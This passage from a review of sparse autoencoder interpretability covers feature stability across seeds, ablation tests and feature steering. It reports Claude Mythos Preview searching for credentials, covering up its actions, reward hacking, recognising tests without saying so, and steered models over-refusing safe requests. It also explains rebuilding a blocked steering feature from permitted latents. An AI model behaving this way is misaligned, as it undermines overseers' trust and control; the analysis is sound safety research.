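| Intervention | Many sampled continuations for each direction and strength | That the model normally acts for this reason |

For a closed model, only the developer can do most of these steps. For Gemma 3, the extra widths and seeds in Gemma Scope 2 make step 2 much easier. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026), for example, uses Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries of 16,384 latents to test whether feature labels hold across languages, scripts and rewordings. It then repeats the analysis on Gemma 3 27B with other widths and sparsities and reaches the same result. Its main finding is a pattern across many features, which is probably easier to reproduce than a finding about one latent.

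Matching individual latents across dictionaries is harder. A fixed cut-off on the similarity of their directions can miss real counterparts. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) describes a latent whose closest matches in two other seeds had cosine similarities of only 0.65 and 0.79, although all three fired most strongly on the same pattern. The usual cut-off of 0.7 would reject the first match. A cut-off can also accept false matches. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that two runs may learn similar directions but assign different activations to the same input. An auditor should therefore also compare where the latents fire.

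Grouping helps most with latents that don't reappear individually but lie in a region of activation space that does. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found such latents by training 96 SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs, but many latents reappeared in nearly every run, a smaller group in almost none, and few were in between.

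The labels partly predicted which latents were unstable. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable latents and 11.3% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two groups apart with 88% accuracy from the labels alone. An auditor should therefore be more cautious about a latent labelled "words containing 'conc'" than about one whose label refers to hiding evidence.

The unstable latents also fired less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, likewise reports that rare and context-specific features vary most between seeds. This is a problem for audits, which often look for rare behaviour. The review adds that combining results from several seeds makes findings more robust but takes more computing power.

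A poor score from a linear probe does not prove that a concept is absent. Shi and colleagues describe two rare features that share a single dimension, one stored as a positive number and the other as a negative one. A simple nonlinear decoder recovers both values almost perfectly, while the best linear prediction leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Removing a feature and its match from another seed

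Nobody appears to have published a rerun of a language-model audit on a second dictionary. The closest experiment is in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026), which used two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP, to test whether removing a feature changes a model's output in the same way as removing the feature's match from an SAE trained with another seed.

Li trained five SAEs in each of three settings, sampled 128 features from each SAE, and matched every feature with one in each of the other four. This gave 2,560 pairs per setting. If $\delta_1$ is the change in the model's output after removing the original feature and $\delta_2$ the change after removing its match, the error is

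$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \|\delta_2 - \delta_1\|^2}{\sum \|\delta_1\|^2}$$

where the sums run over a set of images. A pair passed if $\epsilon$ was at most 0.25, which means that the two changes differed by no more than half the size of the original change. Li fixed this limit before measuring the three settings.

| Setting | Latents per SAE | Pairs that passed | Features that passed in all four other SAEs |
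|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 8% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 33% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 58% |

No pair passed when the second SAE had random directions or when Li shuffled the matches among trained features, so the passes were not due to chance. But similar directions did not guarantee a pass. At layer 6 of DINOv2, 208 of the 512 pairs with cosine similarities above 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder failed.

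Li also tried to replace the original feature with a weighted sum of all the features in the second SAE. In the three settings, this raised the number of passes only from 304 to 345, from 1,057 to 1,104 and from 1,790 to 1,852. This need not contradict what Gerasimov and colleagues found, because two SAEs can cover the same region of activation space even when no combination of latents in one switches on for the same inputs as a given latent in the other. Grouping latents may therefore help an auditor detect a concept in a second dictionary, even if the group doesn't reproduce what a single latent did in the first.

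A cheaper test compares what the two features add at the layer itself, without running the rest of the model. For latents whose directions have a cosine similarity of $c$, the error at that layer is

$$1 + r^2 - 2rc\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the cosine similarity of the two latents' activations across tokens, and $r$ is the strength of the second latent's activations relative to the first's. Two latents of equal strength with $c = \rho = 0.9$ have an error of 0.38, which exceeds the same limit of 0.25. If $c$ is 0.7, the error is at least 0.51, however well the activations agree. The usual cut-off for calling two latents "shared" is therefore far too loose to show that they do the same thing.

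The layer test wrongly predicted the result for the model's output in 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs, depending on the setting, compared with 57 to 86 for a rule based on directions alone. Li added the layer test after scoring the main comparisons, but its advantage held on new images and a second sample of features. One pair repeatedly passed the layer test but failed at the output, with errors of 0.178 and 0.451 on new images. An auditor could use the layer test to screen many pairs and then run the full intervention on the few that support an important finding.

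These percentages may not carry over to language models. The dictionaries were tiny by current standards, and at layer 6 of DINOv2 about 552 latents were active at once, far more than in most published SAEs. The experiment also compared the effects of features without establishing what the features meant. Still, it shows that auditors can't assume a causal result from one dictionary holds for the closest entry in another.

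A feature can also look consistent without having a reliable effect. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) studied features for translation in Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Of the 22 that passed a strict discovery test, only one had robust causal effects.

Broader causal conclusions may be more stable than individual latents. *PhysSAE* (2026) trained SAEs on networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents from different SAE seeds averaged only about 0.35 in cosine similarity, but a measure of how localised causal effects are was stable across networks trained from different seeds. Because that measure compares networks rather than dictionaries, it only indirectly suggests that an audit's conclusion would survive a new SAE.

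### Two measures of whether Mythos Preview recognised a test

Checking a finding against methods that don't use a dictionary can reveal another kind of disagreement. To estimate how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it, Anthropic ran the verbalizer at the start of the model's turns in simulated audits, after removing scenarios that mentioned testing. About 7.6% of turns showed awareness of a test, mostly unspoken, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Of about 2,700 turns from real coding work inside the company, only seven showed unspoken awareness.

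The company also built a probe from the average difference between prompts that called a situation a test and prompts that described the same situation without calling it one. It found the probe somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the verbalizer's results. The measured percentage of turns with unspoken awareness therefore depends heavily on the tool. Another SAE couldn't show which tool is right, because neither uses one. The verbalizer may report a test when a scenario merely looks artificial, and the probe may respond to the wording of its training prompts.

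Anthropic had more confidence in transcripts that both tools flagged, and published four examples, each with a probe score in the top 5%. Double flags are a sensible way to choose transcripts to read, but a few of them don't show that the tools agree. If one tool flagged 7.6% of turns and the other an unrelated 5%, both would flag about 0.38% by chance, or 38 turns in 10,000. Testing for agreement means comparing the observed number of double flags with that chance level.

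*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) points out that the same system card does not compare its two main sets of tools on the same episodes. For the two episodes in which the model covered up what it had done, the card reports SAE features and verbalizer descriptions but no emotion vectors. For episodes in which repeated failure led to reward hacking, it reports emotion vectors but no SAE features.

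The results support two explanations. Something like emotion may drive the model's behaviour, or the model may represent its situation, such as having few options left, and the emotion vectors may pick up only the part that people describe in emotional words. Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to the cover-ups and says in advance what each result would mean. If the vectors' activation stays flat while features for concealment are strongly active, the important signal lies outside what emotion vectors can measure. If the two rise and fall together, the emotional explanation is better supported.

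The missing comparison would take little extra work, since the transcripts already exist and Anthropic has used both sets of tools together when assessing the model's welfare. Agreement between the two sets would still not show that either was complete, because the emotion vectors cover 171 emotions that researchers chose.

### When the model changes and the dictionary does not

A causal finding can also fail when the dictionary stays the same, because a feature's effects can change during training, as they often did for Mythos Preview. Anthropic struggled to find a clear relationship between a feature's effect on behaviour and the change in its activity during training, so a feature that becomes more active may not be the reason a behaviour becomes more common. An auditor who establishes a cause in an early version of a model should repeat the intervention on the version the developer will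 release.

The strength of the intervention matters too. In the transcript where Mythos Preview searched for credentials, suppressing a feature for "unsafe and risky code" stopped the search because the model no longer considered searching and tried ordinary methods instead. Strongly amplifying the same feature also reduced the search, but often because the model recognised the task as unsafe and refused. An auditor would conclude that the feature promotes the search if they tried only suppression, and that it prevents the search if they tried only strong amplification.

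Anthropic trained its SAE on one version of the model from post-training and ran its analyses on several early versions. If a second team trained a new SAE on the final model and got a different result, the cause could be the new dictionary or the changed model. To find out which, the team would have to run both dictionaries on both versions, or at least train the new SAE on the same version as the old one.

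## Steering a model with named features

An auditor turns a feature up or down to test whether it causes a behaviour. A developer can do the same to control a model, for example to make its answers more concise or more cautious. But an auditor only needs an effect large enough to detect, while a developer also needs the rest of the model's behaviour to stay intact. Most tests since 2024 have found that steering with named features changes behaviour but reduces quality more than prompting does.

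### Adding a direction

To steer with a latent, the user adds its decoder direction $d_i$ to the model's activations $x$ at the layer where the SAE was trained, usually on every token:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, d_i$$

A negative strength $\alpha$ pushes the model away from the concept. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so setting $\alpha$ to zero restores its original behavior.

Some researchers clamp the latent instead, which means holding its activation at a fixed value $c$ whatever the text contains. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, encode the activations, change the one entry to $c$, decode the result, and add back the error the SAE made in reconstructing the original. Because the decoder only adds directions together, this simplifies to

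$$x' = x + (c - f_i(x))\, d_i$$

If $c$ is 10 and the latent is already at 4, clamping adds 6 units. Without the error term, the model would run on the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, and its answers could get worse even if the latent were left unchanged.

Researchers often express steering strength as a multiple of the latent's highest recorded activation. They try several strengths on one set of prompts, choose the best, and test it on new prompts. They measure general quality as well as the target behaviour, because a model that only repeats a word related to the target can score highly on the behaviour alone. A useful comparison also includes the unsteered model and a model that is asked for the behaviour in its prompt.

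Templeton and colleagues steered Claude 3 Sonnet by changing the values of individual latents. When they set a latent for coding errors to three times its maximum, the model invented an error message for a correct program. At minus five times the maximum, it gave the output a buggy program would have produced without the bug. When they turned up a latent for addition, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. These latents changed the model's predictions in ways that matched their labels, even on text where they would normally be inactive.

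### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic put a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. The company had amplified a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge. When asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longs to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the intervention as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations.

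Although the edit changed only one direction, the model mentioned the bridge in its answers to most questions. That was the point of the demonstration, but the same edit would not have suited a company that wanted its chatbot to mention the bridge only to tourists.

The demonstration also depended on which dictionary was used. The bridge latent comes from the largest of Anthropic's three dictionaries for the model. The smallest has a latent for popular tourist attractions, which fires on the Golden Gate Bridge but also on the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. A developer who had only that latent would probably have produced a model that talked about tourist attractions in general.

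### A "blue" latent that also adds squares

A latent can also be too narrow for the job. Take the coloured shapes from the first section, and suppose that a user wants more blue but the dictionary has only combinations. With blue on one axis and square on the other, the "blue square" direction is

$$d = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}(1, 1) \approx (0.71,\ 0.71)$$

One unit of steering with this latent adds 0.71 of blue and 0.71 of square. To get a full unit of blue, the user has to raise the strength to 1.41, which also adds a full unit of square. The ratio is the same at every strength. If the latent's top examples are mostly about colour, the catalogue may label it "blue", and the user will have no warning that steering with it also adds square.

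Steering with all the blue latents at once reduces the problem:

| What the user turns up | Blue | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Blue square" at 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue square" at 1.41 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" at 0.47 each | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the last row, the three shapes get an equal push, so the model's preference among them should hardly change. With ten shapes, each would get a push of only 0.1. But the user has to find the whole group, and a search that ranks latents one at a time can miss some of its members.

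In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied four methods that rank latents by how differently they behave on good and bad examples, then steer with the top of the list. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B, they found that some low-ranked latents pointed in nearly the same direction as a linear probe for the target, and they attribute this to feature splitting. They replaced part of each list with close neighbours of the top latents, giving less similar neighbours less weight.

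Adding the neighbours raised the average success rate in all 24 combinations of method, task and model. The gains were only 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, and typically a little over one point. The rankings were therefore leaving out useful latents, but splitting explains only a small part of what limits these methods. The neighbours may also have helped for some reason other than splitting.

### How Ember worked

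Ember, which Goodfire has since deprecated, was the company's commercial interface for steering Llama models. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to find features. A user could search the labels by meaning, or supply two datasets and get the features that distinguished them. The third, Auto Steer, needed only a description such as "be funny" and chose the features and their strengths.

Users could also set features by hand, save the settings in a small file and load them later. Edits could depend on other features. In Goodfire's example, the joke features switch on when the model is talking like a pirate, and generation stops if the pirate features go above 0.75.

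Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* (2024) makes the commercial case for steering with features. Developers can use a slider to adjust how concise a model's answers are, whereas a prompt either includes a request for concise answers or doesn't. A company with ten customer segments could adjust a few sliders for each instead of maintaining ten prompts. Goodfire also showed "Conscious Llama", a set of edits that made the model discuss its own consciousness at length, which the ordinary model doesn't do.

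Sprejer's *Mind the Coherence Gap* (2025) describes the four steps of Auto Steer. It generated examples with and without the requested behaviour, found features that distinguished them, optimised the values of those features, and returned a short list of edits. Auto Steer avoided some of the problems with labels because it chose features by their activity on examples. It could also select several fragments of a split concept. But it could use only the features in Goodfire's dictionary, at the one layer Goodfire had chosen.

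### Whether a feature blocklist can hold

Goodfire removed features related to harmful or dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviours from this menu before release, according to a post on its approach to safety. The company also filtered what users typed and what the model wrote.

Blocking a latent removes one entry from the dictionary, but other entries may still combine to give the same direction. If a dictionary contains "blue", "blue square" and "square", and the provider blocks "blue", a user can turn up "blue square" by 1.41 and turn down "square" by 1. The square components cancel, leaving one unit of blue.

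The same holds for a real dictionary, at least in principle. The residual stream of Llama 3.3 70B has 8,192 numbers per token, and Goodfire's public dictionary for that model kept about 63,200 latents after removals. That is almost eight times as many directions as dimensions, so some weighted sum of the remaining directions will almost certainly equal any direction that Goodfire removed. The sum might need thousands of terms, too many to set by hand, but an approximation with five or ten might be enough to change the model's behaviour. Liu and colleagues found useful steering directions among latents that a ranking had not selected, which is consistent with this.

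The boundaries of the categories are also unclear. Berg and colleagues and DeLeeuw and colleagues both steered with Goodfire features for "tactical deception and misdirection methods", which the filter had left in. Keeping them was useful for research, and the provider may not have classed deception as malicious behaviour, but the example shows how much the available features depend on the provider's definitions.

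A blocklist can still stop casual misuse, because most users will search for a label, find nothing and give up. Goodfire's post doesn't describe any attempt to rebuild a removed feature from permitted ones, which would be the obvious test. A tester could find the combination of five remaining latents that best reproduces a removed one, steer with it, and count the harmful answers. A provider could also add up all the directions a user requests and measure how far the sum points towards a known harmful direction. Filtering the output is more robust than a blocklist or a check on the sum, because it works the same way however the dictionary divides the concept.

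Someone who runs Llama on their own computers can still steer it with any direction they can find, including a difference-in-means vector, which needs no dictionary.

### Side effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Golden Gate Claude was a demonstration without measurements. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) measured how steering affected Claude 3 Sonnet's social bias, political choices and general knowledge. It tested 29 features related to social bias and political ideology, all from the largest dictionary, at strengths from −20 to 20.

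Steering features between −5 and 5 hardly reduced the model's general knowledge, but steering outside that range reduced it sharply. The range was about the same for all 29 features. Two features gave encouraging results within the range. Turning up "multiple perspectives and balance" to 5 lowered the overall bias score by about 3% and the age bias score by 17%, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. "Neutrality and impartiality" also lowered bias in all nine categories, perhaps with a slight loss of accuracy.

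Other features had effects that were unexpected given their labels. Raising "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 increased measured gender bias by 10% and age bias by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration increased them by only 3.9%.

A latent that represented only opposition to abortion could still make Claude more likely to choose anti-immigration answers. Claude was trained on a great deal of text in which the two opinions occur together, and it has learned that people who hold one often hold the other. The dictionary may also contribute to the effect if the abortion latent contains some general conservatism, as "blue square" contains some of "square".

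A prompt can help separate these explanations, since it doesn't involve a latent. If telling the model to oppose abortion also shifts its answers on immigration, the association is probably in the model rather than the latent. In preliminary experiments on the same two topics, Anthropic found that prompts had side effects comparable to those of features. This suggests a finer dictionary would not have removed all of the features' side effects. Anthropic did not vary the dictionary's size, so the study can't show how many it would have removed.

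Other groups also found that steering reduced a model's quality. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini towards refusing harmful requests. The steered model also refused safe requests more often, and its benchmark scores fell.

### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared feature steering with its alternatives on a much larger set of concepts. For each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B, they sampled 500 concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope. Each method had to work the concept into answers to ordinary instructions. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 2 on three things: presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

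$$S = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{c} + \frac{1}{r} + \frac{1}{q}}$$

where $c$, $r$ and $q$ are the three ratings. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a zero on any rating makes the whole score zero. This is a strict measure, and it treats a fluent answer without the concept as no better than gibberish.

Prompting averaged 0.894. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of extra weights, averaged 0.615. Difference-in-means vectors scored 0.239 and SAE latents 0.165. The concepts came from the SAEs' own labels, which should have favoured the SAEs. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that those labels tend to describe single words rather than broader ideas, so bad labels may explain some of the SAEs' poor result.

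A direction that detects a concept well may steer a model towards it badly. Linear probes were among the best detectors in AxBench, with an average AUROC of 0.940, but scored only 0.098 at steering. Using labelled examples to choose the latent that best detected each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

### Choosing latents by their effects

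*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) explains part of this gap by separating latents that detect patterns in the input from latents that affect the output. One latent in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model fires on the word "primary". Turning it up moderately had little effect, and turning it up further made the model write "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent for hair in layer 22 worked much better. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw" with a description of a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

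To find latents of the second kind, the researchers give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", turn the latent up strongly, and check whether the words its direction promotes become likely in the model's output. This output score takes a single pass through the model and needs no labelled data. High scores were common in the last third of the layers and rare in the first half, where most latents act as detectors. In the layers between, latents tended to do neither job clearly. Goodfire's dictionaries sit at about 60% of the depth of their Llama models, so if Llama resembles Gemma in this respect, the features Ember offered came from layers that are awkward for steering.

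The table shows AxBench scores for Gemma 2 9B, with the SAE results of Arad and colleagues alongside the original ones.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (Wu and colleagues) | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA (Wu and colleagues) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference-in-means (Wu and colleagues) | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents (Wu and colleagues) | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, no filter (Arad and colleagues) | 0.293 | 0.387 |
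| SAE latents with output scores of at least 0.1 (Arad and colleagues) | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement, but they compare their filtered latents with AxBench's published figures. Their unfiltered latents already scored higher than AxBench's, presumably because of differences in set-up. Compared with those unfiltered latents, filtering raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

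The filter also discards concepts. In a related experiment, even a much looser threshold of 0.01 removed about 60% of latents. The higher average therefore applies only to concepts that have a good output latent. For other concepts, a user needs a different latent or another method.

Jørgensen and Hansen changed the labels as well. They matched latents in Gemma 2 9B to the tags that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and kept the 50 best matches per site. They chose each latent's steering strength using 20 instructions instead of AxBench's five. On several sites, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score but stayed below prompting. The sparsity of the SAE made little difference. Neither did dropping the output score from the selection, so the steering scores probably depended mostly on the better labels and the choice of strong matches.

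These two studies show that AxBench underrated SAE latents. But their results concern the best latents in a dictionary, while a catalogue user usually starts from a concept and has to take whatever latent exists for it. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering as "controlled damage" that makes a model less useful in production, and consider it more useful for testing whether a label is right.

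### Auto Steer against a prompt

Two studies tested Goodfire's product. In January 2025, Sprejer compared Auto Steer with a plain instruction at the end of the prompt on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, using ten goals such as "be creative" and 30 prompts per goal. GPT-4o-mini rated each answer from 1 to 5 for coherence and for the requested behaviour.

Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and was generally no better than the prompt at producing the behaviour. Using both together gave the strongest behaviour, with the same loss of coherence. In one failure, the model had to write a creative story about a magical forest, but instead of writing creatively it produced a string of words on the topic of creativity, such as "ideas magical ideas forest ideas".

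*Mind the Coherence Gap* also tested a simpler way to choose features. A language model picked three of the ten features whose labels best matched the goal, then set their strengths. On the 70B model, this method beat Auto Steer on both measures. Sprejer calls the project a week-long proof of concept, and Goodfire has since changed its software.

*Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with a measure of correctness. It used 14 steering queries and 171 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with three from each of 57 subjects. The models had to reason in writing before answering.

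| Model and method | Behaviour (1–5) | Coherence (1–5) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, no instruction | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64.1% |
| Llama 8B, prompt | 2.98 | 4.63 | 66.2% |
| Llama 8B, Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46.3% |
| Llama 8B, both | 3.86 | 2.52 | 52.9% |
| Llama 70B, no instruction | 3.09 | 4.95 | 85.5% |
| Llama 70B, prompt | 3.11 | 4.95 | 86.9% |
| Llama 70B, Auto Steer | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73.4% |
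| Llama 70B, both | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79.0% |

Auto Steer lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points on the small model and 12 on the large one, compared with the unsteered models. The drop varied widely between queries. The small model scored 60.8% when steered to be concise and 24.7% when steered to be educational, which is about the same as guessing between four options. Some of the drop may come from formatting errors, because answers without the required tag counted as wrong.

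Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best overall balance. But on the 70B model, the prompt raised the behaviour score by only 0.02 points, compared with 0.48 for Auto Steer. A prompt that barely changes behaviour can be expected to leave accuracy intact. A fairer comparison would strengthen the prompt or weaken the steering until both produced the same behaviour, and then compare accuracy.

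The researchers tested only Auto Steer's default strength. In Anthropic's study, the same feature could be harmless at a strength of 5 and ruinous at 20, so a lower setting might have avoided much of the damage. Trying other strengths would also have tested the slider, Goodfire's main selling point. The Auto Steer study does show that a customer who accepted the defaults would have got a noticeably less accurate model.

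### Amplifying risk until the model refuses

Amplifying a feature more strongly doesn't always produce more of the same behaviour. When Anthropic strongly amplified the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview, as the last section described, the model searched less for credentials and often refused the task as unsafe.

Anthropic's system card for the model describes a "dual role" for features related to transgressive actions. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of notes on the card, these features encode both the action and its negative connotation. On this account, an active feature can draw the model's attention to a risky option, and a very active one can draw its attention to the risk itself.

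This may be a granularity problem. A wider dictionary might have one latent for writing risky code and another for recognizing that code is risky, and a developer could then turn the first down and the second up. But Mythos Preview itself may not represent the two separately, in which case a wider dictionary would not help. To find out, Anthropic could look for both latents in a second dictionary and steer with each separately.

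A feature's label can suggest the wrong way to steer a model. A developer who wants a safer agent might permanently suppress any feature labelled "unsafe". That might stop the model from detecting a security hole during a code review.

### Straight lines and curves

Steering with a latent can push a model into a state it never reaches by itself, even if the latent has exactly the right meaning. Anthropic's 2024 study suggested that added directions may produce internal states that are "ungrammatical" for the model. Goodfire developed this idea in 2026. It argued that steering in a straight line moves activations outside the range a model normally produces, and tried steering along curves instead.

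The days of the week make a convenient example, because they form a cycle. Suppose that a model stores them as seven evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Monday and Thursday are three steps apart, an angle of $3 \times 360°/7 \approx 154°$. If the model is at Monday and a user adds $\alpha$ units of the Thursday direction, the new point's distance from the centre is

$$\sqrt{1 + \alpha^2 + 2\alpha\cos 154°}$$

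With one unit, the point lies in a direction between Tuesday and Wednesday, at a distance of about 0.45, which is less than half as far out as any real day. With ten units, it lies within three degrees of Thursday but about nine times too far out. No value of $\alpha$ gives both the right direction and a normal distance.

Rotating the point 154° around the circle moves it from Monday to Thursday while keeping it at a distance of 1 from the center. If the user stops partway, the point is on a real day or between two of them. To do this in a real model, a researcher would collect activations for all seven days, fit a curve through the average for each day, and move the activation along that curve while leaving the rest of it unchanged.

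A finer dictionary does not solve this problem. If an SAE has a separate latent for every day, a user can cleanly swap Monday for Thursday by setting Monday to 0 and Thursday to 1. But a half-and-half mixture lies on the straight line between the two days, only 0.22 from the centre of the circle. The list of latents also doesn't give the order of the days, which a user needs to find the curve. That order is obvious for days, but for a quality such as politeness or caution, the researcher would first need examples at several known levels, and the curve would depend on those examples much as a probe does.

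Steering in a straight line works well enough when the required move is so short that the curve is nearly straight over that distance. This would fit Anthropic's finding that modest steering strengths did little harm, although they could also have done little harm simply because the changes were small.

### Finding the cause of a failure

When steering fails, the user sees too little of the target behaviour or too much of something else, and this looks much the same whatever the cause. Comparing results across steering strengths and methods helps to narrow down the cause.

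| Likely cause | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | The same side effect accompanies the target at every strength | Steer with a group of related latents, or with one from another dictionary |
| The model's own associations | A prompt for the same behaviour has the same side effect | Compare the two at equal levels of the target behaviour |
| Strength | Answers are good at a low setting and break down at a higher one | Try several strengths, including some well below the default |
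| Location | The target stays weak at every strength that leaves the text fluent | Try a later layer, or a latent with a higher output score |
| Geometry | The target appears only at strengths that take activations outside their usual range | Compare steered activations with ordinary ones, then move along a fitted curve |

Steering strength is the easiest cause to test, so it makes sense to test it first. Several causes can occur together. The magical forest story, for instance, could result from too much strength, from features that represent talk about creativity rather than creative writing, or from both. If the features were wrong, a lower setting would make the text readable again but no more creative.

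The effect of granularity is the hardest to isolate. None of these studies kept the layer fixed and steered towards the same concept with latents from dictionaries of different widths, but Gemma Scope 2 makes this experiment possible. A researcher could choose 50 concepts, find the best latent or group of latents for each at every available width, and adjust the steering strengths until the target behaviour is equally common across widths. Any remaining difference in side effects would then come from how each dictionary divides the concept.

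## Designing dictionaries for more than one level of detail

A developer who publishes one SAE at one width fixes the level of detail for everyone who uses it. Someone who wants to steer with a "blue" latent may find only "blue square", and an auditor may rely on a "contracts" latent that doesn't fire on leases. The developer can reduce these problems before release by publishing several dictionaries, training one dictionary with several levels, or changing the kind of unit a dictionary contains. Each option has drawbacks, and none has yet produced a canonical list.

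### Releasing several widths

Leask and colleagues advise choosing the SAE size that suits the task. Users can do this only if the developer publishes SAEs of several sizes, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope 2.

If each dictionary is twice as wide as the last and training compute is proportional to width, training the whole series takes less than twice the compute of training the largest dictionary alone. For example, dictionaries with 2,304, 4,608, 9,216, 18,432 and 36,864 latents have 71,424 in all, or 1.94 times as many as the largest.

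Users also have to evaluate each dictionary and work out how the entries relate. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) cites an estimate that when a dictionary's width doubles, only about a third of the latents represent new concepts, while the rest describe familiar concepts more sparsely.

A developer can help users by linking dictionaries of different sizes. Bussmann and colleagues trained SAEs with 30 to 10,000 latents on a small model trained on children's stories, and built a viewer that traces latents from one size to the next. In the 300-latent SAE, one latent fires on "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". Its counterpart in the 1,000-latent SAE doesn't fire on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name has its own latent there. Someone with only the larger dictionary could easily miss that the counterpart leaves out these names.

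Publishing dictionaries of several widths shows users that granularity is a choice, but they still have to choose the level of detail themselves. It also does not fix the gaps in the wider dictionaries.

### Nesting small dictionaries inside a large one

A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries at once. The smallest consists of the first latents in the list, and each larger one adds more. In their main experiment, Bussmann and colleagues used dictionaries of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. All five have to reconstruct the activations without help from latents further down the list:

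$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \|x - \hat{x}_m\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of dictionary sizes, and $\hat{x}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$, with weight $\alpha$, discourages dead latents.

To see why the early latents stay broad, suppose that the activation for "Lily" is the sum of two directions of length 1 at right angles, one for female words and one for the name. An ordinary SAE can rebuild this sum with a single "Lily" latent that points between the two directions, leaving the "female words" latent off. A Matryoshka SAE might have "female words" in its small dictionary and "Lily" only in its large one. If "female words" fires, the small dictionary's squared error is 1, because only the name is missing. If it stays off, the error is 2. The large dictionary can rebuild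 the activation perfectly either way, so keeping the broad latent on gives the lower total error, although absorption would still free one active latent for use elsewhere.

This protection applies only between levels. If a broad latent and a narrow one first appear at the same level, every term in the loss includes both or neither, so the narrow latent can still absorb cases from the broad one.

On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, Bussmann and colleagues compared the design with a BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of tokens. With 40 latents active on average, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It typically needed one latent to identify a word's first letter, while BatchTopK needed three. But its reconstruction was slightly worse, explaining 70% of the variance instead of 72%, and it took about 50% longer to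 train. The Matryoshka SAE also did much better on SCR and TPP, but Chanin found in a later audit that those two measures were unreliable.

The developer still has to choose the sizes of the levels. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing the sizes at random for each batch, which avoids fixed boundaries, but fixed sizes scored slightly better on Gemma. A Matryoshka SAE offers several levels of detail in one dictionary. If the developer publishes the boundaries, readers can tell a latent's level from its position, but not which broader latent it belongs to.

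### Giving each latent a parent

Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build that relation into the dictionary. Their SAE assigns narrow latents to broader parents, and a child can fire only when its parent does:

$$f^*_c(x) = \begin{cases} f_c(x) & \text{if } f^*_p(x) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_c$ is the child's activation before this rule, and $f^*_c$ and $f^*_p$ are the final activations of the child and parent. A parent can't be inactive where one of its own children fires, but a latent elsewhere in the tree could still absorb some of the parent's cases.

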